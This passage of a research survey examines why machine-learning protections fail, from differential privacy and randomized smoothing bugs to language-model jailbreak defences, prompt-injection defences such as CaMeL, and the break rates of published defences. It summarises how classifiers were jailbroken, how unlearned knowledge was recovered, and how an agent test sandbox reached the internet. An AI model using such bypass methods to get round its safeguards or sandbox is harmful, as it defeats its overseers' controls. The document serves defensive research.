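Companies often leave these details out. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that values of ε span a wider range in industry than in academic research, and that industry discloses too little about its settings. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, from the same blog, separately lists projects that mention the method without publishing their settings. In 2025, the OpenDP project and its collaborators announced a public registry in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*. OpenDP's *Deployments Registry* explains that the registry's tiers reflect how much detail an entry gives, not how good the protection is. If a company says its product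 uses differential privacy but doesn't disclose ε and the unit it protects, outsiders have no specific guarantee to check.

### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training makes classifiers more robust but proves nothing about attacks that nobody has tried. Randomized smoothing does offer a proof, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much it can guarantee. The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common answer and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change to the picture shorter than R can then alter the result, where

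R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values, which run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

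The proof is based on the worst classifier that fits the observed probabilities. Changing the picture shifts all its noisy copies equally, and the classifier whose accuracy falls most has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. With two classes and the numbers above, a shift of 0.5 reduces its accuracy from 90% to 61%, so the majority vote is still right. A shift of 0.64 reduces it to 50%. Every other classifier that fits the probabilities does at least as well, so the theorem holds regardless of how the classifier works.

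Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which left up to a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate and took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. An answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds. More noise allows larger radii but makes the classifier less accurate:

| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Correct and certified at that radius |
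|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

These radii are small. A change of length 1.0 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255, but an ImageNet picture usually has about 50,000 pixels (224 × 224). Changing every colour value in it by 8 levels, the usual bound in CIFAR-10 tests, would give a length of 12.2. Turning a patch of 10 × 10 pixels from black to white gives a length of 17.3, so the certificates don't cover even a small sticker. An attacker who stays within the radius may also be able to make the system abstain, because the practical version declines to answer when the vote is close.

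### False theorems, false assumptions and faulty code

A protection with a proof can fail in three ways. The theorem can be false, meaning that its conclusion doesn't follow from its assumptions. The theorem can be correct but rest on an assumption that the real system doesn't meet. Or the method can be sound but the code can implement it incorrectly. An attacker may benefit equally from all three, but only a false theorem requires abandoning the method.

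### Faulty implementations

In 2022, Stevens and colleagues published Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips values inside each layer of the network. They reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which beat the previous state of the art by a factor of 30. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) checked the claim with a *privacy audit*, an attack that measures how much a system actually leaks.

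They took one digit, gave it a wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They then trained 100,000 models with this picture in the data and 100,000 without it. Their test flagged a model if its loss on the picture was below 2.64. It flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the picture and 174 of the others, a ratio of 28. At ε = 0.21 the ratio should be at most about 1.23. After a generous allowance for chance, the true positive rate was at least 4.491% and the false positive rate at most 0.274%, so

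ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.79

The code divided by the batch size one time too many. Each batch held 4,096 pictures, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. Stevens and colleagues acknowledged the error and began increasing the noise, which makes the model much less accurate. This was a partial break, since the test still failed to identify 95% of the models trained with the picture.

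Training 200,000 models is practical only for tiny models, although Tramèr and colleagues estimated that 1,000 would have been enough to refute the claim. Newer audits add many test records to a single training run and measure how many an attacker can identify. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) studies the limits of this method, which can underestimate the leak.

In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this work by looking inside the software. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the noisy results. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs in one record, reusing the recorded noisy results. Any value outside the noisy steps that still differs has leaked information about that record. The tool also compares the change in each noisy step's input with the sensitivity that the programmer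 declared. If a program doubles a count before adding noise but declares a sensitivity of 1, the input changes by 2 and the tool reports an error.

They audited 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. Some examples:

| Library | Fault |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Limited extreme values, then computed the statistic from the original data |
| Synthcity | Could set the noise to zero under some settings |
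| Diffprivlib | Calculated sensitivity from only one end of a variable's range |
| MOSTLY AI | Ran two noisy steps but counted the privacy loss of one |
| Opacus | Used the exact size of the dataset, which its privacy definition treats as secret |

The faults vary a lot in severity. The Opacus fault matters mainly for small datasets, and one in SmartNoise SQL only made the software report a weaker guarantee than it could have. The tool found no violations in the tested parts of OpenDP, Google's library, JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy and PipelineDP. The researchers stopped examining each implementation at its first fault, so the total is a minimum. Most of the errors were in the code around the standard noise-adding steps, and the researchers recommend libraries that let programmers combine only vetted components.

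### Batches that the proof did not describe

The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes that every record has an independent chance of entering each batch. Most software instead shuffles the data and cuts it into equal batches, which is faster. Abadi and colleagues said in 2016 that they shuffled in practice and assumed independent picks "for ease of analysis". Many later developers did the same.

When data is shuffled and split into 10,000 batches, each record appears in exactly one. If a record instead has a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering each batch, there is a 37% chance that it never appears, and the proof relies on this kind of uncertainty.

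*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) calculates the effect of shuffling batches in a simplified version of DP-SGD. With 10,000 batches, σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the usual analysis gives an ε below 1.96, but the true value with shuffled batches is above 10.99.

*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) then audited real training runs. For one small image network with a claimed ε of 1, the audit measured an ε of at least 3.46 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. The largest gaps needed small batches and an attacker who could insert specially chosen gradients. These results still contradict the published values, because a differential privacy guarantee must hold against the strongest attacker. Developers can repair the method by picking batches independently, and *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues,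 2024) offers a practical way to do this on large datasets.

### Rounding and timing

Proofs about noise usually assume exact real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, illustrated the danger with noise that is always even. If the true count is either 10 or 11, an odd result proves that the count is 11, no matter how large the noise is.

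Real software has a subtler version of this fault, in which rounding makes some results impossible for a given true count. In one of Mironov's examples, where the true count is either 0 or 1, a result of 1.5 + 2 × 2⁻⁵² could come only from 1, and 1.5 + 3 × 2⁻⁵² only from 0. A result that only one dataset can produce violates the strict definition (δ = 0) for every ε. All four general-purpose systems then available to the public had this flaw, and an attacker needed only a few queries to exploit it. Mironov also published a fix with its own proof.

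Ten years later, *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (Haney, Desfontaines et al., 2022) found related flaws in several open-source libraries. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate et al., 2022), from the same month, reported that "essentially all" such libraries added too little noise to sums, because rounding can let one person change a sum by more than the theory allows. Both papers provided fixes.

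To avoid rounding, some libraries generated whole-number noise by simulating coin tosses until the first head. Larger noise required more tosses and so took longer to generate, which meant the repair introduced a timing leak. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) showed that someone who can time the computation can estimate the noise and subtract it. The attack on a protected sum succeeded up to 99.65% of the time. The theorem limits what the published answer reveals, but it does not cover the running time.

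Rounding errors can also invalidate robustness certificates. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked other kinds of certificate and found adversarial examples that the certificates had ruled out for up to 15% of the images they tested on a small digit-recognition network. Subtracting a fixed safety margin from the certified radius wasn't a reliable fix, because the rounding error depends on the data and the model.

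*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) breaks the guarantee of randomized smoothing with a classifier that detects traces of rounding. The classifier subtracts a fixed number from its input, adds it back and checks whether the result equals the input. Smoothing certified that the answer would not change within a radius of 1.26, but it changed at a distance of about 0.8. The theorem is supposed to cover every classifier, including contrived ones like this. A company could use the same trick to get impressive certificates on a known test set for a product with no real protection. Voráček and Hein's corrected procedure needs almost no extra computation for images, and it gave nearly the same certificates as the original procedure on the ordinary classifiers they tested.

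### Threats outside the definitions

Differential privacy hides whether one record was in the data, but it doesn't hide facts that the rest of the data would reveal anyway. If a study finds that a gene causes a disease, an insurer can apply the finding to a carrier who never took part. A secret that appears in many people's records also gets much less protection than one that appears once. When a company collects raw data and adds noise only before publishing, it can still see all the raw data.

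Smoothing has a similar gap, because a certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and that answer can be wrong. The coding rule excludes failures of this kind, but they matter to anyone who takes "private" or "certified" in its everyday sense.

### Whether anyone has refuted a core theorem

None of these attacks refutes the basic theorems of differential privacy, the analysis of DP-SGD with independently picked batches, or the radius formula for smoothing. Each successful attack inside the threat model traces back to a false assumption or faulty code:

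| Claim | Cause of failure | Result | Time to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four general-purpose privacy systems, 2009 to 2012 | False assumption: exact numbers | Full break | About three years for the oldest |
| Values of ε for DP-SGD with shuffled batches, from 2016 | False assumption: independent batches | Partial break | Nearly eight years |
| Smoothing certificates computed in ordinary arithmetic, 2019 | False assumption: exact numbers | Partial break | Three years and five months |
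| Backpropagation Clipping, 2022 | Faulty implementation | Partial break | Less than a month |

This good record comes from a few central results that many researchers have checked and reused. Proofs for individual algorithms are less dependable. Tramèr and colleagues describe errors in implementations or proofs of differential privacy as "surprisingly common", so a new method deserves an audit even if it comes with a proof.

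## Why the protections failed and what the survivors share

When a protection with a proof failed, the cause was a false assumption or faulty code. The other failures are harder to sort because many of the claims had no stated assumptions to check. The last five rows of the table list protections whose main claim still stands.

| Case | Property claimed | What the claim rested on | What gave way | What remains |
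|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image defences that hide the gradient | Small changes rarely fool the classifier | Known attacks failed | Attackers found ways around the useless gradient | Usually nothing |
| Federated learning | Privacy for phone users | The data stays on the phone | Updates reveal some of the data | Averages over many phones reveal little |
| InstaHide | Nobody can practically recover the pictures | Blending and random sign flips | Each picture appears in many encodings | Little or nothing |
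| Green list with a secret key | Outsiders can't learn the lists | The cost of a complete table | A partial table was enough | Detection of unedited text |
| Glaze | Image generators can't copy a style | Tests against some countermeasures | Common image tools undid it | Little against anyone who cleans the picture |
| Harry Potter unlearning | The model can't recall the books | A familiarity score | Other questions brought out the knowledge | Fewer mentions of the books |
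| RMU | Jailbreaks find no dangerous knowledge | Failed jailbreaks and simple classifiers | The knowledge was still in the weights | Low scores in ordinary use |
| Twelve language model defences | Attacks rarely succeed | Mostly known or weak attacks | Attacks adapted to each defence | Some value against unskilled attackers |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Universal jailbreaks are impractical | Thousands of hours of human attacks | More attempts, then an automated search | Most jailbreaks fail |
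| PyTorch's restricted loading | Opening a file can't run code | A short list of permitted types | Flaws in the loader | Fewer ways to attack |
| OpenAI's test sandbox | Agents can't reach the internet | Containers and network controls | An unknown flaw in a package server | A redesigned sandbox |
| Privacy values for shuffled training | The leak stays below ε | A proof about independent batches | The software shuffled instead | The theorem, if batches are independent |
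| Adversarial training | Partial robustness to small changes | Training on strong attacks | Nothing inside the claim | The same partial robustness |
| SISA | No trace of a deleted record | Retraining without the record | Nothing known | The full claim, at a high cost |
| Filtered training data | Missing knowledge is costly to restore | The model never saw the text | Nothing within the tested budget | Resistance to long fine-tuning |
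| Safetensors | Opening a file can't run code | The file contains no instructions | Nothing known | Safe loading, but not a safe model |
| Core privacy and smoothing theorems | A stated limit on leaks or changed answers | Proofs | Some software, but no theorem | The limit, under its assumptions |

### Five possible causes

Researchers most often blame static evaluation, which means testing a defence against a fixed set of known attacks. This explanation fits the image defences, the unlearning methods and most of the twelve language model defences, whose builders had mainly shown that known attacks failed. Nasr and colleagues add that builders often design the defence using the same attacks they test it on, so it does well against them but badly against new ones. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found a likely mechanism: defences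 trained on labelled examples often react to wording that looks like an attack, whatever the writer intended.

But a poor test explains only why the builders thought a system was strong, not why it was weak. Adaptive testing by the builders wasn't enough either, since ten of the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had been through it. Some measurements also exaggerate the difference between static and adaptive tests. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the static figure covers 420 cases and the adaptive one only a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so part of the 20-point gap may come from the choice of cases.

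Other builders correctly described a structural property of their system but wrongly assumed that it implied the security users cared about. Federated learning does keep data on the phone, but attackers could recover the data from the model updates. InstaHide does scramble its pictures, but attackers could recover them from the many encodings. RMU does make a model write gibberish about hazardous subjects, but attackers could recover the knowledge from the weights. Where static evaluation also applies, this mistake is the better explanation because it accounts for the weakness itself. Structural properties can still provide protection, as they do in safetensors and SISA. A safetensors file contains no instructions, which almost directly implies the promise that opening it runs none.

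Some claims would have held if the system had matched its description. Training software shuffled records that the proof assumed it picked independently, and computers rounded numbers that the proofs treated as exact. The inventors of the secret green list also made a false assumption, that an attacker would need a nearly complete table. Almost any failure can be blamed on a false assumption afterwards, so this explanation is most useful when the builders stated the assumption beforehand and other people could check it.

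Errors in code or configuration caused the failure of PyTorch's loader and part of the failure of OpenAI's sandbox. Developers can usually correct such errors and keep the design. Sabre also involved faulty code, but it was in the test, and correcting it showed that the defence gave almost no protection.

Finally, some goals may be unattainable as stated. Zhang and colleagues proved this for strong watermarks under two assumptions, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that no model can be made impossible to fine-tune, since anyone with the weights can edit them. But ordinary paraphrasing and simple statistics broke the green-list watermark, and neither depends on an impossibility theorem. Knowing that a goal is unattainable helps more in predicting whether a repair will last than in explaining why the first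 version broke.

Two cases fit this scheme badly. No single mistake explains the breaks in Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic tested them with hundreds of motivated people and warned that some universal jailbreaks might get through, and the attackers seem to have succeeded mainly through persistence. OpenAI's sandbox failed for too many reasons to fit, including an unknown flaw in the package server and the decision to continue the test after an alarm.

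### Incentives and peer review

In 2020, Carlini gave three reasons why leading conferences kept accepting broken defences. Testing a defence properly is difficult, especially for people trained in machine learning rather than security. There were too few qualified reviewers for the 50 to 100 defences submitted to each of the latest conferences at the time. And even if reviewers missed the flaw in only 4% of 75 submissions, three broken defences would be accepted.

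The third reason is that inventors gain nothing from testing their defences thoroughly. Someone who breaks their own defence after six months of work has a negative result, which is hard to publish. Carlini doesn't accuse anyone of testing badly on purpose. Strong attacks take time, and few people put in that time when nobody requires it and a successful attack would undermine their paper.

He also said that reviewers pushed researchers to claim too much. They tended to reject a defence unless it claimed to work in every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, so good papers with narrower claims weren't published. If he is right, published defences are a skewed sample, because reviewers rejected some of the claims most likely to hold.

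This is one experienced attacker's account of academic conferences, and it can't explain the failures of products that never needed a reviewer's approval. Companies can also change the incentives, as Anthropic did when it paid outsiders to break its classifiers, and the outsiders succeeded within about a week.

AI may ease the shortage of reviewers. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini et al.) tested whether AI agents could break image defences without help. The best combination of agents broke 87% of simplified, homework-style defences but only 37% of real ones. Of the individual models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real defences and the later Opus 4 broke 30%. Current models would probably do better. Even a 37% success rate would let a conference reject many broken defences before a person read them.

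### Misleading tests of privacy defences

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found similar problems in privacy research. They studied five defences that give up the guarantee of differential privacy to try to make the model more accurate. Researchers usually test such defences with *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data.

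The usual test averages over all records, which can hide a serious leak. Suppose an attack identifies 450 of the 500 most unusual records in a dataset of 50,000 and none of the others. The average success rate is 0.9%, but the people behind those 500 records have almost no privacy.

Aerni and colleagues therefore measured the leak on 500 *canaries*, records chosen to stand in for the most vulnerable ones. They trained 64 models on CIFAR-10 pictures so that they could compare models trained on a given canary with models trained without it. The leak was 2 to more than 50 times as large as a test on the whole population suggested. The theoretical argument for one defence ignored interactions between records. A record can affect what a model learns about similar records, leaving traces that a proof about each record separately would miss.

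The earlier tests had also used weak attacks and left out an obvious comparison, DP-SGD tuned for accuracy. DP-SGD protected the canaries better than any of the five defences, even with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. Its clipping and noise evidently helped even without a useful guarantee.

### Problems that are harder to define and measure

Rando and colleagues argue that the shift to language models has made these problems worse. An attack on an image classifier has a clear aim and a numerical limit on changes to the image, whereas a jailbreak is meant to produce "harmful" text, which has no formal definition, and the attacker may write anything. Unlearning a whole subject is also vague. A model can learn the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and fan discussions without seeing the books, so deleting the books from the training data would not define what it means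 to forget them.

Measurement has become harder too. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a defence that used the same judge as its filter would automatically get a perfect score. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a small comparison of seven models, found that the ranking changed with the choice of judge. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat. Anyone can run a standard program against an image defence, but the best attacks on language models still tend to come from people, as Nasr and colleagues found.

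Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the older Claude Opus 4.5, on which prompt injections in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. Some tasks are evidently much harder to attack than others, so nobody can work out the risk from repeated attempts using the one-attempt figure alone.

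Rando and colleagues also report three objections to their view. The first is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. The second is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb in any context, whereas an image classifier must still recognise guacamole when it is in the picture. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. The third is that newer models are harder to attack, which is supported by UK AISI's later finding that one jailbreak took 40 times as long. But Rando and colleagues note that a model can fail less often on average without being protected against the worst case, and UK AISI still broke every system it tested.

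Vague definitions make failures harder to recognise and repairs harder to check, but they can't be the main cause of failure, because the image defences had exact definitions and also failed.

### What the survivors have in common

SISA, filtered training data and safetensors all remove what the attacker wants, so the developer doesn't have to recognise an attack. A model that wasn't trained on a text can't repeat it, and a file without instructions gives the loader nothing to run. The protection fails when what was removed comes back another way, such as when a search tool puts the missing knowledge into the prompt.

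Adversarial training, smoothing and differential privacy leave the asset in place, and the protection claimed for them is limited and rests on assumptions that others can check. Nearly all the surviving defences visibly reduce accuracy, need more computing power or remove knowledge. Developers who report no such drawback may not have measured it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that most tests of agent defences leave out false alarms, and that stopping 95% of attacks is of little use if the defence also blocks 40% of legitimate actions.

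Some newer defences against prompt injection apply the same lessons. Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Developers largely solved that problem by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, so the database treats the text only as data. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so the new defences put the control outside the model.

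One of them, CaMeL, labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, and a fixed program checks the labels before the agent acts. If text on a web page leads the model to try to email a private file to a stranger, the program can block the email because the stranger isn't allowed to read the file. CaMeL completed 77% of a set of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. No attack within its threat model succeeded. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) likewise observes that lasting defences tend to depend on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from.

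### Whether the claims are only too small to break

A narrow claim about a defense can remain true even if the defense protects people very little. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the changes smoothing is guaranteed to withstand are typically smaller than changes people can't see. Willison observed in June 2026 that Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, and that it described the jailbreak behind a US government response as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The government was worried even though Anthropic's claim still held. Adversarial training has also held up in large part because the claims made for it are modest.

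Comparing protections with the same aim gives a fairer test. PyTorch's restricted loader and safetensors were both meant to open files without running code. Researchers broke the loader, but safetensors has no known break. RMU and filtered training data were both meant to leave a model without dangerous knowledge, but only the filtered models withstood long fine-tuning. Because the protections in each pair claimed the same thing, the size of the claim can't explain why only one survived. The survivors probably lasted because the asset had been removed.

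Differences in scrutiny could still partly explain which protections have survived. Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, writes that even in cryptography, confidence in an algorithm means only that many smart people have tried for a long time to break it and failed. Adversarial training and differential privacy have had years of such scrutiny. CaMeL and similar systems have had far less, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the evidence for them comes from static tests, which had also made the twelve language model defences look strong.

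Progent, one such system, checks each of an agent's actions against fixed rules. In a small test, it cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The test used a weak model and a single attack template, so the results are only slight evidence that Progent would withstand a determined attacker.

Observation cannot refute the claim that a protection needs one of these features, because a counterexample would have to be a system that lacks the feature and is known to be secure. Herley argues that no observation can establish that a system is secure.

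## How often protections have been broken

A good count of failures can show how often protections of a given kind turn out to be insecure, though it cannot show that any particular one is secure. Good counts are rare because researchers mostly attack whatever defences interest them. Published results are therefore better evidence about those defences than about defences in general.

### Why thirteen out of thirteen is not a base rate

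A *base rate* is how often something happens across a whole population, such as the share of all published defences that a skilled attacker could break. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences against adversarial examples, nearly all for image classifiers, and broke every one at least partly. Treating the thirteen as a random sample would give an estimated base rate between 77% and 100%.

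The researchers chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, not at random, and their reasons for choosing some of them show that they already had doubts. They picked one because it relied on a "common misconception" about how to detect adversarial examples. They picked k-winners-take-all because it was designed to hide its gradient, which earlier work had called a fundamental flaw. They reported every result.

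An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of 200 published defences are breakable, and that experts who read the papers can tell which ones nine times out of ten. They will suspect 90 of the 100 breakable defences and 10 of the 100 sound ones. If they attack 13 of these suspects, the chance that all 13 break is 23%. If they instead picked 13 at random from all 200, the chance would be about one in 12,000.

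Keeping only one defence per idea, instead of one per paper, also reduces the number that have survived. Adversarial training is the main idea that has survived, and Carlini et al. note that dozens of papers propose variants of it that differ only in training details.

### Six sets of defences, ranked by how researchers chose them

Athalye and colleagues came closest to a census. They tested every ICLR 2018 paper that met their stated rule, so their opinion of a paper could not affect whether they included it.

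Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a larger but less complete set of more than 50 models from 35 papers. They used models that inventors had published or were willing to share, and retrained others from published code. Several inventors didn't reply or couldn't supply a model. If inventors who suspect a weakness are slower to share their models, this set leaves out some of the weakest defences.

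For *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) picked a "representative variety" of one type of defence, those that adjust themselves while in use. The choice of defences in the remaining sets depended more on the attackers' judgement.

| Set | How the researchers chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 defences | Every accepted paper that met a stated rule | 7 of 9 at least partly broken |
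| Models from 35 papers, 2020 | Recent conference papers with a model or code available | 20 of 58 tests found accuracy more than 10 points below the claim |
| Self-adjusting defences, 2022 | A variety of one type | None of 9 significantly better than a fixed defence |
| Detectors, 2017 | Ten methods from seven recent papers | 10 of 10 broken |
| Language model defences, 2025 | Well-known defences covering many techniques | 12 of 12 at least partly broken |
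| Defences against adversarial examples, 2020 | One per idea, some of them already under suspicion | 13 of 13 at least partly broken |

The two sets with the least room for judgement are also the only ones in which a substantial share of the defences survived.

### Calculating the rate for ICLR 2018

Seven out of nine is 78%. The figure has no sampling error for that conference, because the study covered every paper that qualified. Applying it to other years and conferences is uncertain, because that means generalizing from nine papers to a much larger number.

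A *Wilson interval* measures this uncertainty. It contains the true rates under which a result like seven out of nine would not be surprising. If p̂ is the observed share, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.778 and n = 9, this gives 0.695 ± 0.242, or about 45% to 94%. A simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), is a poor choice for so few cases because it would give 51% to 105%, and a rate can't exceed 100%.

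Other ways of counting the same papers answer different questions:

| Count | Share | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 9 | 78% | 45% to 94% | How often can experts at least partly break a published defence of this kind? |
| 6 of 9 | 67% | 35% to 88% | How often did their first attempt leave little or no protection? |
| 7 of 13 | 54% | 29% to 77% | What share of all the defence papers at the conference did the study break? |

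The only partial break was of Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy under the original attack. In the July 2019 version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues cut this to 3% with changes of the same size, raising the number of full breaks from 6 to 7 of 9. That number is unlikely to rise much further, since *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still described adversarial training, one of the two surviving defenses, as robust in May 2026.

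The figure of 7 out of 13 counts as unbroken four papers that were outside the study's scope and were never attacked in it. If all four had failed, the share would be 11 out of 13, or 85%. That is unlikely, because at least two of them had proofs, but the chance of a break for a defence paper picked at random from that conference is known only to be between 54% and 85%.

### A larger set and the choice of threshold

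Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models that involve no randomness. Accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, more than ten percentage points lower for 13, and more than 30 points lower for 8. The break rate is therefore 98%, 27% or 16%, depending on how large a shortfall counts as a break.

The coding rule counts a break as partial only if it leaves the protection clearly weaker than claimed. A ten-point shortfall meets that standard, but adversarial training's three-point drop (from 47.04% to 44.04%) arguably does not. The 27% figure is therefore the fairest of the three.

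The 27% figure is still much lower than 78%, because many of the 49 models are variants of adversarial training and because AutoAttack isn't tailored to any particular defence. Results for k-winners-take-all show how much tailoring can matter. AutoAttack reduced one version's accuracy from a claimed 52.4% to 18.5%, while an attack Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defence reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16%. The 27% is therefore a minimum for this set of models.

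Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on classifiers that use randomness, and in seven of them accuracy was more than ten points below the reported figure. This proportion happens to match the ICLR result, but the nine tests covered only three papers, so they are much weaker evidence than tests of nine separate defences would be.

### Watermarks, unlearning, privacy and language models

Most studies of watermarks, unlearning and privacy defences have tested a few prominent methods rather than working from a full list of published claims. For example, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr tested five privacy defences, and Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods. These studies are good evidence about the methods they tested, but they can't show how often protections across a whole field are broken.

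Contest results do not always measure the share of protections that were broken. The winners of the NeurIPS watermark contest removed 95.7% of the marks, but that is a share of pictures rather than of watermarking methods, and the organisers had chosen the methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which entrants found more than 60,000 exploits against 19 commercial AI systems, which is a count of exploits rather than of broken systems. A system with one exploit and a system with 10,000 would both count as broken, even though the first would take far more work to attack.

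### The post-quantum cryptography competition

Cryptography provides a much larger cohort. In 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published 69 complete designs for encryption and digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Cryptographers spent the following years attacking them, and *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counted the designs with known breaks as of 1 November 2023.

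| Group | Designs | Known breaks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those, chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those, not chosen by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Bernstein is a sharp critic of NIST, so his safeguards against bias matter. He worried mainly about *p-hacking*, in which a researcher splits the data in many ways and publishes only the interesting results. He therefore used a well-known pool of designs that someone else had assembled, and compared only selections that had actually happened. He left out the third and fourth rounds because they involved few designs, which attackers had had little time to work on.

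He counted a design as broken only if someone had shown publicly that the smallest version of the original 2017 design was easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher with 2¹²⁸ possible keys. If the evidence was unclear, he counted the design as unbroken. He ignored errors in software, and he didn't hold a design's failure against a repaired successor. He checked his list of first-round breaks against another published list, explained every disagreement, and attached his data and programs to the paper.

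Even so, the rates are high. If each of the 28 designs that NIST chose had a 10% chance of failing, ten or more would fail in only about one in 4,000 competitions. Many of the breaks were also severe. Bernstein gives the attacks on 20 of the 33 designs the easiest rating on his scale, which mostly means that someone had carried them out. An attack that took about ten minutes on a single processor core broke one of these designs, SIKE, a few weeks after NIST selected it for the fourth round. At the other extreme, EMBLEM missed its security target by a factor of about 128, and nobody has demonstrated an attack on it. The 20 most severe cases are 29% of the submissions, which is closer to a rate of full breaks.

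The smaller contest that produced AES gave a similar result. Bernstein cites his earlier estimate, based on 15 designs submitted to it, that a new cipher had about a one in three chance of being publicly broken within a year.

These figures are lower than the 78% for image defences, and the real difference is larger because cryptographers use a much stricter definition of a break. Carlini compares the two standards in his slides on the ICLR results. A cipher should limit an attacker's chance of success to 2⁻¹²⁸, and cryptographers call it broken if the chance is 2⁻¹²⁷. In machine learning, researchers consider a defence good if attackers beat it half the time, and broken if they always beat it. By the cryptographers' standard, adversarial training would already have been broken when it was published.

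Breaks are known for 36% of the designs that NIST chose and 10% of those it passed over. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would have had less than a 1% chance of doing this badly, but the calculation assumes that the designs fail independently. Four of the ten broken designs that NIST chose used the same kind of mathematics and were broken together. If they count as one design, the rate for NIST's choices drops to 28%.

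Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured fast designs that were less secure. The designs it chose may also have attracted more attackers, while designs with similar weaknesses went unexamined after NIST dropped them. If attention explains much of the gap, a known break rate partly measures how hard people have looked for breaks. This would apply at least as much to machine learning, where most defences never enter a public competition.

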